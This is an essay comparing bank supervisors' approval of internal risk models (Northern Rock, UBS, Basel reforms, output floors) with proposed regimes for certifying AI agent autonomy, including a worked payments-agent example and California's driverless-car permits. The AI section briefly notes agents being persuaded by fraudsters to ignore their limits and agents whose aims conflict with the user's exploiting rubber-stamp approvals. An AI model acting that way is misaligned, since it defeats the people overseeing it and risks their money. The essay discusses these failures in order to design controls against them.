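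On 29 June 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's bank supervisor, approved Northern Rock's credit risk models. Approval could substantially reduce the capital a bank had to hold. Under the first Basel rules, mortgages carried a 50% risk weight, so £1 billion of them required £40 million of capital. If a bank's model justified a 20% weight, the requirement would fall to £16 million. On 25 July Northern Rock told investors that the "benefits of Basle II" allowed it to raise its interim dividend by 30%. It also planned to pay out about half its underlying earnings, up from around 40%, and to buy back shares. The blogger notasheepmaybeagoat (2007) highlighted these statements from the bank's results a few months later in *Northern Rock interesting angle*.

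The markets that funded the bank froze on 9 August, two weeks after the announcement. Northern Rock could not sell its next large batch of mortgage securities, and by September it needed emergency support from the Bank of England. When the news got out on 13 September, depositors queued to withdraw their savings, in the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The run stopped only when the government guaranteed the deposits. In February 2008 the government nationalised the bank.

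The credit models may have done the job they were approved for well. By the bank's own account, its share of borrowers in arrears was less than half the industry average. Its mortgages didn't bring it down, though there were reasons to worry about how they would perform if house prices fell. A bank can have sound mortgages that will repay it over 25 years and still be unable to repay a loan due next week, and its capital doesn't solve this because capital isn't spare cash.

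The FSA's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007 and published a summary in March 2008. For the first year and a half, a department that mainly supervised insurers was responsible for the bank, and the FSA had extended the gap between major reviews from two years to three (The CFO, *Risk lessons from the FSA*). Supervisors met the bank only eight times in the whole period and never gave it a programme for reducing its risks (Moore 2008, *The blame game*). The auditors found that work on liquidity had been "squeezed out" (Pollock 2008, *FSA's many failings*).

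The authority that had approved the bank's estimates of default had paid little attention to how the bank funded its loans, and it did not claim otherwise in the approval. But the bank used the approval to justify larger payments to shareholders, a decision that concerned the whole bank.

### Calm data, missing risks and slow corrections

These cases involve different faults, and a cure for one would not have cured the others.

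Nearly every VaR model relied on data from calm markets. The five banks studied by O'Brien and Szerszen used between one and five years of past prices, about three on average. In mid-2007, a three-year history went back only to 2004 and included nothing like the crisis that followed. A longer history would have helped with shares or interest rates, because it could have included the market turmoil of 1998. It would have helped much less with super senior CDOs, which had never been through a collapse in American house prices.

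Northern Rock's credit models estimated losses on mortgages and did not cover liquidity, so better mortgage data would have made no difference. UBS had a similar fault, since its controllers did not allow for how quickly a market can dry up. At both banks, only a separate limit or test could have covered the missing risk. The FSA's chairman told MPs that the consequences of the credit crunch had been "nearly impossible" to predict, but he admitted a gap in the authority's stress tests, according to *FSA under fire over Northern Rock*.

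The models were also slow to adjust after the evidence had arrived. Three of the five American banks used historical simulation, in which the bank applies past price changes to its current positions, ranks the results, and takes the loss at the 1% point as its VaR. With 750 days of data, that is roughly the eighth-worst day. If markets suddenly become much more volatile, the first extreme loss goes to the top of the list and pushes the others down one place, so the VaR rises only to what used to be the seventh-worst loss. The VaR reflects the new conditions only after about eight such days, each of which counts as an exception. Banks also added new price data about a month late on average.

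The multiplier was supposed to make up for this, but it was too small. Supervisors could raise it from three to at most four, an increase designed for VaRs that were somewhat too low. During the crisis, the average VaR at the two worst banks was less than 30% of an accurate VaR, which is the loss they exceeded on 1% of days. Even with a multiplier of four, these banks would have needed less than 40% of the capital that an accurate model would have required with the normal multiplier (4 × 0.3 = 1.2, which is 40% of 3).

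### When many banks act on similar models

Jon Danielsson, who later wrote with Uthemann about AI in financial regulation, has long argued against treating market movements as independent of what banks do, as the account above does. In papers from 2004 and 2009, he, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand described how banks' reactions to their risk models can make prices more volatile.

Suppose twenty banks each hold €1 billion of the same bonds, which have a daily standard deviation of 1%. Each bank's VaR is €23.3 million, exactly its limit. Bad news then raises the estimated standard deviation to 1.25%. To get back under the limit, each bank has to sell €200 million of bonds. One bank could probably sell that much unnoticed, but together the twenty have to sell €4 billion on the same day, to buyers who have heard the same news. The price falls further, and if this raises the estimate to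 1.5%, each bank must sell another €133 million.

Every bank in this example measured its risk correctly and obeyed its limit. The models went wrong because they were estimated from a period when the banks weren't all selling. The feedback works the other way in good times, when low volatility reduces the VaR, which lets banks buy more, which supports prices and keeps volatility low. A model fitted to those years partly measures the effect of the banks' own buying. If the argument is right, twenty banks with the same excellent model could be more dangerous than twenty with different mediocre models, and supervisors who approve models one bank at a time would miss that danger.

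The evidence that VaR models did this in practice is mixed. In 1998 the daily results of the six banks that Berkowitz and O'Brien studied were only weakly related. Their correlations were mostly below 0.2, though roughly twice as high over five-day periods, and the banks' VaRs showed no common pattern. In 2007 and 2008 VaRs did rise together, but O'Brien and Szerszen point out that this took months, as new data replaced old, and doubt that so slow a rise could set off the violent selling described in the theory. They also cite Adrian and Shin, who find that large institutions' VaRs follow market volatility with a delay and argue that this still makes banks take more risk in good times and less in bad ones.

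A VaR model that adjusts quickly has fewer exceptions, so it does better in the backtest, but it also leads every bank to sell at the same time. Although the slow models of 2007 measured risk badly, their slowness may have caused less panic selling than better models would have.

Banks can also act alike without similar VaR figures. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the CDO business in its last years depended on UBS, Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and others keeping the super senior slices that nobody else wanted. UBS's desk was convinced it could sell its $50 billion of these slices at short notice. One bank with a modest holding might have been able to do that, but by 2007 the obvious buyers already held large amounts of the same securities. This shared exposure seems to deserve more weight than the feedback through VaR limits, because it doesn't depend on how fast anyone's model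 reacted.

### How much of the damage came from the models

There is a good case that the models were a minor cause, and that banks failed because they borrowed too much, relied on funding that could be withdrawn at short notice, and had supervisors who weren't paying attention. Northern Rock fits this account closely. The parliamentary Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* blamed the bank's directors for a "reckless business model" and said its supervisor, the FSA, had "systematically failed" in its duty. The bank had also depended on wholesale funding for years before the FSA approved its models, which had been in force for six weeks when the markets froze.

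The dividend was also small. The planned payment was about £60 million, according to Property Week, so the 30% increase would have cost roughly £14 million at a bank with £100 billion of assets. Keeping the money would not have saved the bank. The approval might have done real harm if the crisis had come two years later, after the share buybacks.

UBS's losses are harder to explain without its models. Leverage was part of the problem, but a bank's capital requirement limits its leverage, and the models helped set that requirement. In the illustration above, $221 million of capital supports $50 billion of securities, or more than $200 of securities for every dollar of capital. Blaming leverage for the losses therefore means partly blaming the VaR model. But removing the model would not have solved much by itself, because Basel II's standardised approach also gave low weights to securities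 with top ratings, based on the same mistaken belief about them.

The models probably did most harm at UBS by making cruder controls seem unnecessary. UBS did not limit the size of its balance sheet, because it expected to control risk by other means. It charged its traders the same for funding, whatever they bought, because it believed its risk controls were sensitive enough to catch any problem. A cap on the face value of CDOs would have required no forecast of house prices and no opinion about ratings. Senior managers had been discussing limits on balance sheet growth since 2005. A risk committee turned down a request for hard limits in March 2007, and UBS finally introduced them in the middle of that year, after it had bought the securities.

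## How banks bent their models, and what regulators changed

UBS's risk controllers seem to have believed the figures they approved. Colliard proposed distinguishing such honest errors from strategic ones by checking whether a bank's estimates become more optimistic when it has more to gain from optimism. Economists have since run versions of that test on loans in Germany and the United States and on the trading books of large international banks.

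### Default estimates in Germany after approval

When Germany adopted Basel II in 2007, its larger banks moved to internal models one loan portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve each model first. For several years, a bank estimated the probability of default for all its company loans, but only the estimates in approved portfolios affected its capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares loans in approved portfolios with those in portfolios still awaiting approval. The data come from the German central bank's credit register and contain about 297,000 yearly observations of loans of at least €1.5 million, made by 45 banks, from 2008 to 2012.

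| | Approved model sets the capital | Standardised approach sets the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average risk weight | 49% | 62% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks predicted fewer defaults in portfolios where an approved model set their capital than in their other portfolios, but the model-based portfolios had more. The estimates for those portfolios were too low in all five years, which included a recession and a recovery.

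The two groups contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two banks at once, one with an approved model and one still waiting for approval. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital required for an unsecured €100 loan from €5.19 to about €6.

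Required capital rises most steeply when the estimated probability of default is low, so a bank reduces its requirement most by lowering its estimates for the safest borrowers. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. In the quarter with the highest estimates, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the prediction. Random errors would explain some of the gap in the lowest quarter, since any group chosen for its low estimates will include many that are too low by accident. But random errors should also have made the highest estimates too high, and they were too low as well. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have increased the required capital for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

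When an existing loan moved to an approved model, its estimate did not change significantly, so banks do not seem to have lowered their old estimates. The problem was concentrated in new loans. Banks underestimated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. One possible reason is that staff stopped entering unfavourable information into the model when it was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers.

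A more innocent explanation is also possible: a bank whose model happens to be too optimistic about a company will offer it a cheap loan and win its business, so the bank accumulates borrowers it has misjudged. Behn and colleagues reply that the banks charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests that someone in the bank knew these loans were riskier than the model estimated. This is a good reply, because an optimistic bank should charge less. But they had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for fewer than 12,000 observations. They do not accuse the banks of outright fraud.

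Supervisors had approved these models, and the banks had to validate them every year. But the supervisors examined one model at a time, so they had few defaults to judge it by, and they did not see the interest rates. Pooling data that supervisors already collect might help, an idea EBA staff explored in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026).

### Different estimates for the same loan

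In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each makes its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates of 15 banks for more than 14,000 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Each bank's estimate was measured against the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates were 25% below the median on average, and another's were 69% above it.

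Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimate about 0.07 percentage points lower. Over whole portfolios, the gap between the estimates of weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about one percentage point, enough to change risk-weighted assets by up to a third.

A bank that likes risk might hold little capital and also be sincerely optimistic about its borrowers. To remove any permanent difference in attitude, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and low capital still went with lower risk estimates. The link was stronger for companies without publicly traded shares, where there is less public information to check the bank's estimates against. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, as if the people setting the rates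 knew things that the estimates left out.

Plosser and Santos measured bias relative to other banks. They did not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so the study cannot show which banks were right. The median is also a weak benchmark, because on average only 2.4 banks reported an estimate for each loan. Some of the banks were still on a trial run, so their models did not yet set their capital, although the banks could expect the models to do so later.

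Other research on shared loans is less damning. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks disagreed widely, but that only a few had default estimates that were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace part of the disagreement to differences in credit models and private information, as well as to incentives.

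The German and American results also differ on which borrowers showed the strongest effect. Behn and colleagues found the most understatement for the safest borrowers and took this as a sign of incentives, because the capital formula is steepest there. Plosser and Santos found the effect of low capital strongest for the riskiest borrowers and also took this as a sign of incentives, because a bank has to cut a high estimate by more to save the same amount of capital. Since incentives could explain either pattern, each is weaker evidence for them.

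### More exceptions when equity is low

A VaR is easier to check than a default estimate, since the bank's results show within a day whether the loss exceeded it. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks for 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would produce. But the average combined a calm period with almost no exceptions and a crisis with far too many, as in the studies of American banks described earlier.

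Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, after allowing for market conditions that affected every bank. Extra risk alone should not cause this, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher VaR.

Bad models could also produce this pattern, since a bank that was badly prepared for the crisis would lose equity and then keep having exceptions, without anyone intending to mislead the supervisor. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues looked at the boundary between the green and amber zones. The fifth exception in a year brings extra scrutiny and adds 0.40 to the multiplier, while the sixth adds only another 0.10, so a bank that has just crossed the boundary has less reason to avoid further exceptions. Banks just above the boundary had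 almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Some difference would be normal because exceptions cluster, but model quality is unlikely to jump at exactly the point where the penalty does.

They also found that reported VaR followed past market volatility less closely at banks with low equity. This suggests that the choice of volatility inputs was one way of keeping VaR down. But it doesn't establish intent, because the data would look the same whether a manager deliberately picked a low volatility figure or kept postponing an unwelcome update.

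Incentives very probably influenced the banks' risk estimates, since the pattern appears in different countries and in both loans and trading. The evidence for deliberate deception is much weaker. Intent matters if a supervisor wants to punish someone, but the bank is short of capital either way.

### Identical portfolios, different results

In January 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of an exercise in which 15 international banks ran their market risk models on the same hypothetical portfolios. For a diversified portfolio, the banks' capital requirements ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. Supervisors had imposed different multipliers, which explained some of the spread, and some came from modelling choices such as how much past data to use.

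A second exercise that December used more realistic and complicated positions. The Basel Committee again found large differences, which typically grew as positions became more complex. It also warned that results may vary more for hypothetical portfolios than they do in practice. For example, a bank may model a product carelessly because it rarely trades it.

The Committee's study of loans, published in July 2013, was somewhat more reassuring. Up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights reflected real differences in what they owned. The remaining variation could still raise or lower an outlying bank's capital ratio by as much as two percentage points.

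These exercises showed that investors could not directly compare two banks' reported capital ratios. They can't establish intent, or even which bank was wrong, because the bank with the lowest figure might have had the best model. Forcing all the models to agree would have a drawback if Danielsson is right that banks with identical models tend to sell at the same time.

### Stressed VaR and expected shortfall

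Regulators had started changing the rules before most of this evidence appeared. They first addressed the models' reliance on data from calm periods. In July 2009 the Basel Committee added a second capital charge, based on stressed VaR, to the ordinary one. To calculate it, a bank applies its model to its current positions using data from a 12-month period of severe losses, such as 2007 to 2008.

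For the portfolio of shares and dollars in the first section, ordinary VaR led to required capital of about €2.2 million. If prices fluctuated twice as much in the stress period, stressed VaR would add €4.4 million, bringing the total to €6.6 million. Unlike the ordinary VaR amount, the added €4.4 million would not shrink during a long calm period. But a stress period can only contain disasters that have already happened, and in 2006 UBS could not have found a bad year anywhere in the history of super senior CDOs.

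Expected shortfall addresses a different fault, which is that VaR does not measure the size of the worst losses. The Committee set it at 97.5%, so it is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. If results follow a bell curve, the change makes little difference, because this average is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR. The change matters for positions like that of the trader who sells insurance against a crash with a 0.1% daily chance. If the crash would cost €10 million, it adds nothing to the 99% VaR, but it makes up 4% of the worst days (0.1 out of 2.5) and so adds about €400,000 to the expected shortfall.

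That works only if the model includes the crash. Expected shortfall is also harder to backtest than VaR because a supervisor has to judge the average size of a few extreme losses, so banks still count VaR exceptions.

The new standard bases expected shortfall on a stress period, so it no longer needs a separate stressed VaR. It also assumes that some positions take much longer than ten days to sell, up to 120 days for the least liquid. This would have mattered for UBS, whose traders expected to sell their securities within a month. The Committee said in its October 2013 announcement of a draft of these rules, reposted by beSpacific, that it had drawn on its investigations of why banks' results varied. EU banks will keep calculating stressed VaR until the postponed standard takes effect there.

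### Taking the model away

For operational risk, the Committee abandoned internal models altogether. Basel II had let banks estimate how large a loss from fraud, lawsuits or failed systems should occur only once in 1,000 years. Hardly any bank had enough data on large losses to do this, and the results depended heavily on assumptions that supervisors could neither confirm nor refute.

The final Basel III package of December 2017 replaced these models with a formula based mainly on the size of the bank's business, measured by a "business indicator" built from its income and expenses. For a bank with an indicator of €2 billion, the formula gives 12% of the first billion plus 15% of the second, or €270 million. The Committee's version then adjusts this result for the bank's losses over the past ten years, but countries may leave this step out, and the EU did. A European bank therefore can't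 lower the charge by bending a model or by preventing fraud.

For credit risk, the same package kept most models but set minimum values for their inputs. For example, a bank may not use a probability of default below 0.05% for a company, up from 0.03%. This stops the most extreme estimates, but it would have done little about the understatement in Germany. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average estimate was 0.06%, already above the new minimum, while the actual default rate was 0.53%. A minimum high enough to correct that would have given safe and average companies the same estimate.

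### The output floor

The output floor limits how much a bank's models can lower its total risk-weighted assets, whichever inputs they use. Once the floor is fully in force, as the data company Credit Benchmark explains, that total can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. Because the floor applies only to the total, a high figure for one portfolio can offset a very low figure for another.

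Suppose the mortgages in the second section are the bank's only assets. The standardised approach gives risk-weighted assets of €10 billion, and the bank's model gives €7 billion. The full floor is €7.25 billion, so the bank needs €580 million of capital instead of €560 million. If the bank then adopts a model that gives €6 billion, it still needs €580 million. Without the floor, it would need €480 million.

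The advantage of this method is that the supervisor doesn't have to find the fault in the model, or even know it has one. A comparable rule for AI would keep some minimum of human control however good a system's record looked. But the floor still allows models to understate risk moderately. In the German data, the average risk weight under approved models was about 80% of the average under the standardised approach. The two groups of loans weren't identical, but a bank with that ratio across its whole balance sheet would clear a 72.5% floor without correcting any estimates.

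In late 2026 the floor is only partly in force. Under the schedule in EU law, it started at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026, and reaches 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the floor for the example bank is €5.5 billion, which is too low to raise even the more favourable model's figure. The EU also lets banks use reduced standardised weights for some mortgages and unrated companies when they calculate the floor, in some cases until the end of 2032. The UK plans to introduce its floor in January 2027, at 60%.

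The largest American banks already have to use the stricter of the two results, which is roughly equivalent to a 100% floor. On 19 March 2026 the US agencies proposed another package of changes to their capital rules, according to a post by the law firm Simpson Thacher on Columbia Law School's blog.

### Simple rules or better models

Some critics thought regulators should have replaced the model-based rules instead of repairing them. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, made the best-known case for this in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), a speech he wrote with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane argued that regulators also do better with simple rules when the future is very uncertain. A complicated model has many parameters, and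 with data from only a few crises, the estimates will fit accidents in the data instead of lasting patterns. Complexity also gives banks more places to hide risk. The Basel rules had by then grown from 30 pages in 1988 to more than 600.

He preferred the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without risk weights. Among about 100 large banks, he found that the pre-crisis leverage ratio was better than the risk-weighted ratio at separating the banks that later failed from those that survived. UBS illustrates why. The 3% minimum leverage ratio that Basel III later introduced would have required $1.5 billion of capital for the bank's $50 billion of super senior securities, compared with $221 million under the VaR model in the earlier illustration.

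A weakness in Haldane's evidence is that most of the banks outside the United States didn't have to meet a leverage ratio at the time, so they had little reason to manipulate it. Any measure may predict well until people's profits depend on it. Behn and colleagues raise the same objection to having supervisors write the models themselves, because banks would adapt to those too.

Defenders of models can predict how banks would adapt to a leverage ratio. It requires the same €3 million of capital for €100 million of government bonds as for €100 million of loans to struggling companies. The loans pay more interest, so a bank constrained by the ratio has a reason to sell the bonds and make the loans. Banks had the same incentive under Basel I, which is why regulators turned to models. The low risk weights for AAA securities in Basel II's standardised approach likewise rewarded anyone who could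 structure securities to get a AAA rating.

Banks can also manipulate the capital side of a ratio. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* examines the EBA's 2011 order that European banks raise their capital ratios. Banks substantially increased the capital they reported by changing regulatory adjustments, without a matching increase in equity, and national authorities appear to have tolerated it. A leverage ratio uses much the same measure of capital, so it would have been vulnerable to the same manipulation.

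When the Committee proposed strict limits on credit risk models in 2016, GlobalCapital objected in *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* that banks' ability to measure their own risks was at the core of Basel II. *Banks Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) gives a theoretical argument for keeping that ability and strengthening the penalties. It shows how a regulator could set capital requirements and penalties together so that a bank does best by reporting its true risk. The results of Begley and colleagues suggest that this is difficult in practice, because the threat of a higher capital requirement next year deters a bank least when it is desperate for capital now, and many banks are desperate at the same time in a crisis.

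A later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), favors simpler rules, such as leverage ratios, combined with strong equity requirements. The evidence that banks' models understated risk supports the review's case against relying on models alone. It doesn't support relying on a leverage ratio alone, which nobody has tested in the same way. The Basel Committee kept the models and added both the output floor and the leverage ratio. The resulting system is not simple, but its measures limit different risks. The leverage ratio constrains a bank that accumulates supposedly riskless securities, as UBS did, while the risk weights constrain one that swaps its government bonds for loans to struggling companies.

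## What an approval of AI autonomy would cover

When a supervisor approves a bank's internal model, the decision specifies the model, the loans or trading desks it covers, and any conditions. Most AI agents go through no such approval, but researchers and regulators have designed parts of a procedure for one. Their designs differ on whether approval should apply to how an agent deals with its user, the AI model inside it, or the job an organisation gives it.

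### Autonomy levels and certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy by how much the user still has to do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* they describe five levels, each named after the user's role. For the invoice-paying agent in the first section, the levels might work like this:

| Level | User's role | How the company would pay its invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk does the work and asks the agent for help, such as finding a purchase order |
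| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the invoices, and the clerk can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and prepares the payments, and asks the clerk's advice on matters such as a disputed delivery |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, and turns to the clerk only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential payment |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything, and the clerk can only read its log or switch it off |

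An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and working environment. To get one, the developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the level claimed. The body would then run its own private tests. A certificate would show that the agent involves its user as promised, but not that it does its task correctly, such as paying the right suppliers.

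Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by testing it first with no human help. If it completes a large enough share of the tasks, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, testers repeat the tasks with a person who approves or rejects its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches the pass mark. This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which is close to measuring capability, although the framework is meant to separate capability from autonomy. The pass mark also counts all mistakes equally. An agent that pays 99% of test invoices correctly may fail on exactly the forged ones, much as a VaR model can have few exceptions and still miss the losses that matter.

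The levels are too coarse for the decision the company has to make. An agent that needs consent for every payment and one that needs it only above €500 would both be level 4, because in both cases the user's job is to approve. A useful certificate would have to list amounts, suppliers and accounts as well as a level.

### Approving models the way regulators approve aircraft

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposed that a US regulator should approve the most capable AI models roughly the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. It would have to estimate how the model's capabilities would grow during training and show that it had taken agreed safety and security measures.

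During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, called the certification basis, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating the conditions for legal release and the precautions the developer had to maintain afterwards. A bank applying to the ECB also has to address a list of requirements, but it doesn't need permission to build the model. *Certified Safe* would start oversight earlier because someone could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could use it internally, before any release.

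The proposal cites the safety of American commercial aviation as evidence that approval works. With more than ten million flights a year, the industry had only two deaths from 2010 until the proposal was written. That count leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft and let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking.

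*Certified Safe* also describes a case from 1937 that shows how much depends on the list of requirements. An American drug company's laboratory cleared a new liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the regulator only 60 days to reject a new drug.

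Two of the main difficulties described in the proposal are writing a complete list of requirements and devising reliable experiments for each. Both are harder for a general-purpose model than for an aircraft, because the same model may pay invoices for one customer and write software for another. A regulator could make this more manageable by approving the model and the job separately. For example, the deployment card might allow the model to move money only within limits approved for that use.

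### The OCC's questions for examiners

The OCC's framework of 4 November 2026, issued as OCC Bulletin 2026-54, focuses on the job an AI system is given. It calls AI "super intelligence" and covers sixteen topics, from privacy to internal audit. Its main principle is that controls may need to be stricter where a failure would do more harm. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based program that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A bank's risk tiers may reflect the consequences of failure, how much agency the AI has, and how closely people oversee it. Morrison Foerster adds that the tiers may also reflect whether people can reverse the AI's actions.

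The OCC's framework does not bind banks. The OCC does not expect banks to measure themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks do not apply for approval under the framework and the OCC does not issue a decision, so a bank may let a payments agent work alone before an examiner asks about it.

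State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have similar material. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September. These partly fill the gap the OCC (2026) left when it excluded AI agents from its April guidance on model risk, but they don't create a permission that examiners could grant or withhold.

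### A payments agent asks to work alone

Suppose the company in the example receives 2,000 invoices a month. Half are for less than €500 and come from existing suppliers. These smaller invoices average €160, so they add up to about €8,000 a day over 20 working days. The agent prepares every payment and a clerk approves it. The company now wants the agent to pay these smaller invoices without the clerk's approval, and hires a certifier to assess it.

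The application would first state what the agent may do. The agent may read invoices, orders and delivery records, and pay from one account. It may pay an invoice only if the amount is below €500, the invoice matches an order and a delivery, and the supplier's bank details have not changed for 90 days. The company should also list what the agent may not do, including adding suppliers, changing bank details and altering its own permissions. A bank similarly has to say which trading desks or classes of loans its model will cover.

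A limit of €500 per payment does not cap the total damage, because the agent could repeat a mistake hundreds of times. The company therefore adds a limit of €10,000 a day. If nobody noticed a fault for three days, the agent could misdirect at most €30,000. The company's bank should enforce these limits and the list of permitted suppliers. If the limits exist only in the agent's instructions, they fail when the agent misreads them or a fraudster persuades it to ignore them. The daily limit works without anyone forecasting how likely a failure is, as would have been true of a cap on the face value of CDOs, which UBS never set.

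For three months, the agent proposes payments and the clerk decides whether to make them, much as a bank supervisor may insist on a trial run for a trading model. But the clerk may stop reading the proposals, and the trial would then produce few corrections even if the agent performed badly. Feng and colleagues warn of this "rubber stamping" and of agents with aims that conflict with the user's, which could exploit the user's inattention to get riskier actions approved.

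The certifier can guard against this by having a second person process a random sample of invoices without seeing the agent's proposals. It can also plant forged invoices, much as a bank's validators run a risk model on invented portfolios. If the clerk approves the forgeries, the clerk's other approvals are weak evidence.

Once the agent works alone, someone who doesn't rely on it to get the work done should check a sample of its payments every day. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework mentions monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Here, those events include attempts to pay someone outside the list. The bank would block such a payment, so the company would lose no money, but it should still count the attempt as a bank counts an exception. After two attempts in a month, say, the agent would lose its permission until someone had found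 the cause.

Material changes should reopen the approval. Under Feng and colleagues' scheme, a certificate can lapse when the agent's technical specifications or working environment change, although a minor change might qualify for a quicker review. For the payments agent, material changes would include a new version of the AI model, access to the supplier database and a move to different accounting software, but not new wording for its reminder emails.

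The ECB can let a bank introduce a new credit model while withholding nearly all of the capital saving. The company could take the same approach while the certifier examines a material change to the agent. The new version could start work at once, but with a limit of €50 per payment.

If the certifier withdraws its approval, the clerk has to go back to approving each payment. At three minutes each, 50 payments a day take two and a half hours, so the company must keep someone who has the time and still knows the suppliers. The company could keep this fallback ready by having the clerk process one day's invoices each month without the agent, as banks keep theirs ready by running the standardised calculation every month.

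### Permits for driverless cars

California already runs a system of this kind on public roads. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) makes manufacturers test their cars with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to offer a commercial service. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* sets out the rules the agency completed in spring 2026. The rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, plus a "safety case" for the hardware, software and operations.

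A manufacturer must also have its permit modified when it makes certain changes, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Among the human backups, people who drive the cars remotely need a permit, while those who only assist the cars need an ordinary driving licence, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

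The two testing stages add up to 100,000 miles, roughly what an American driver covers in seven or eight years. Most drivers have no serious crash in that time, so the distance shows little more than basic competence. The DMV therefore relies heavily on its power to take permits away.

The DMV used that power against Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so Cruise could return to the supervised stage, just as the payments agent would go back to being supervised by the clerk.

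The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said Cruise had not at first shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, which Cruise disputed. A certifier that relied on the company's own records of its agent's actions could be shown only part of what happened, which is a good reason to get the payment records directly from the bank. Cruise never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024. A bank supervisor that withdraws approval of a model has less reason to fear destroying the business, because the bank can fall back on the standardised approach.

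A supervisor can soften that choice by narrowing the approval's scope. On 17 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, from the state's freeways. Because of recent incidents, it had called the cars an "imminent hazard" there, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). This resembles withdrawing a bank's permission to use its internal model for a single trading desk.

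Bank supervisors count exceptions against a published table, but the DMV judges hazards case by case. Covington notes that the DMV may also revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define. This discretion let it act against Cruise after a single crash, without waiting for statistics, but manufacturers can't predict what will lose them a permit. California has set a penalty in advance for one narrower problem. From 2028, a company may be fined up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

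### When the output is an action

The comparison with banks has weaknesses that the car permits don't remove. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve staff members in a personal capacity, examines several of them. It points out that a credit model produces an estimate, which people usually have time to question before anyone loses money. By the time anyone notices an agent's mistake, the money may already be gone. The size of the error then matters less than how far the damage spreads and whether anyone can undo it.

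They reply to their own objection by adapting a formula from credit risk. A bank calculates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the loan it would lose and the amount outstanding. For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee propose:

Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

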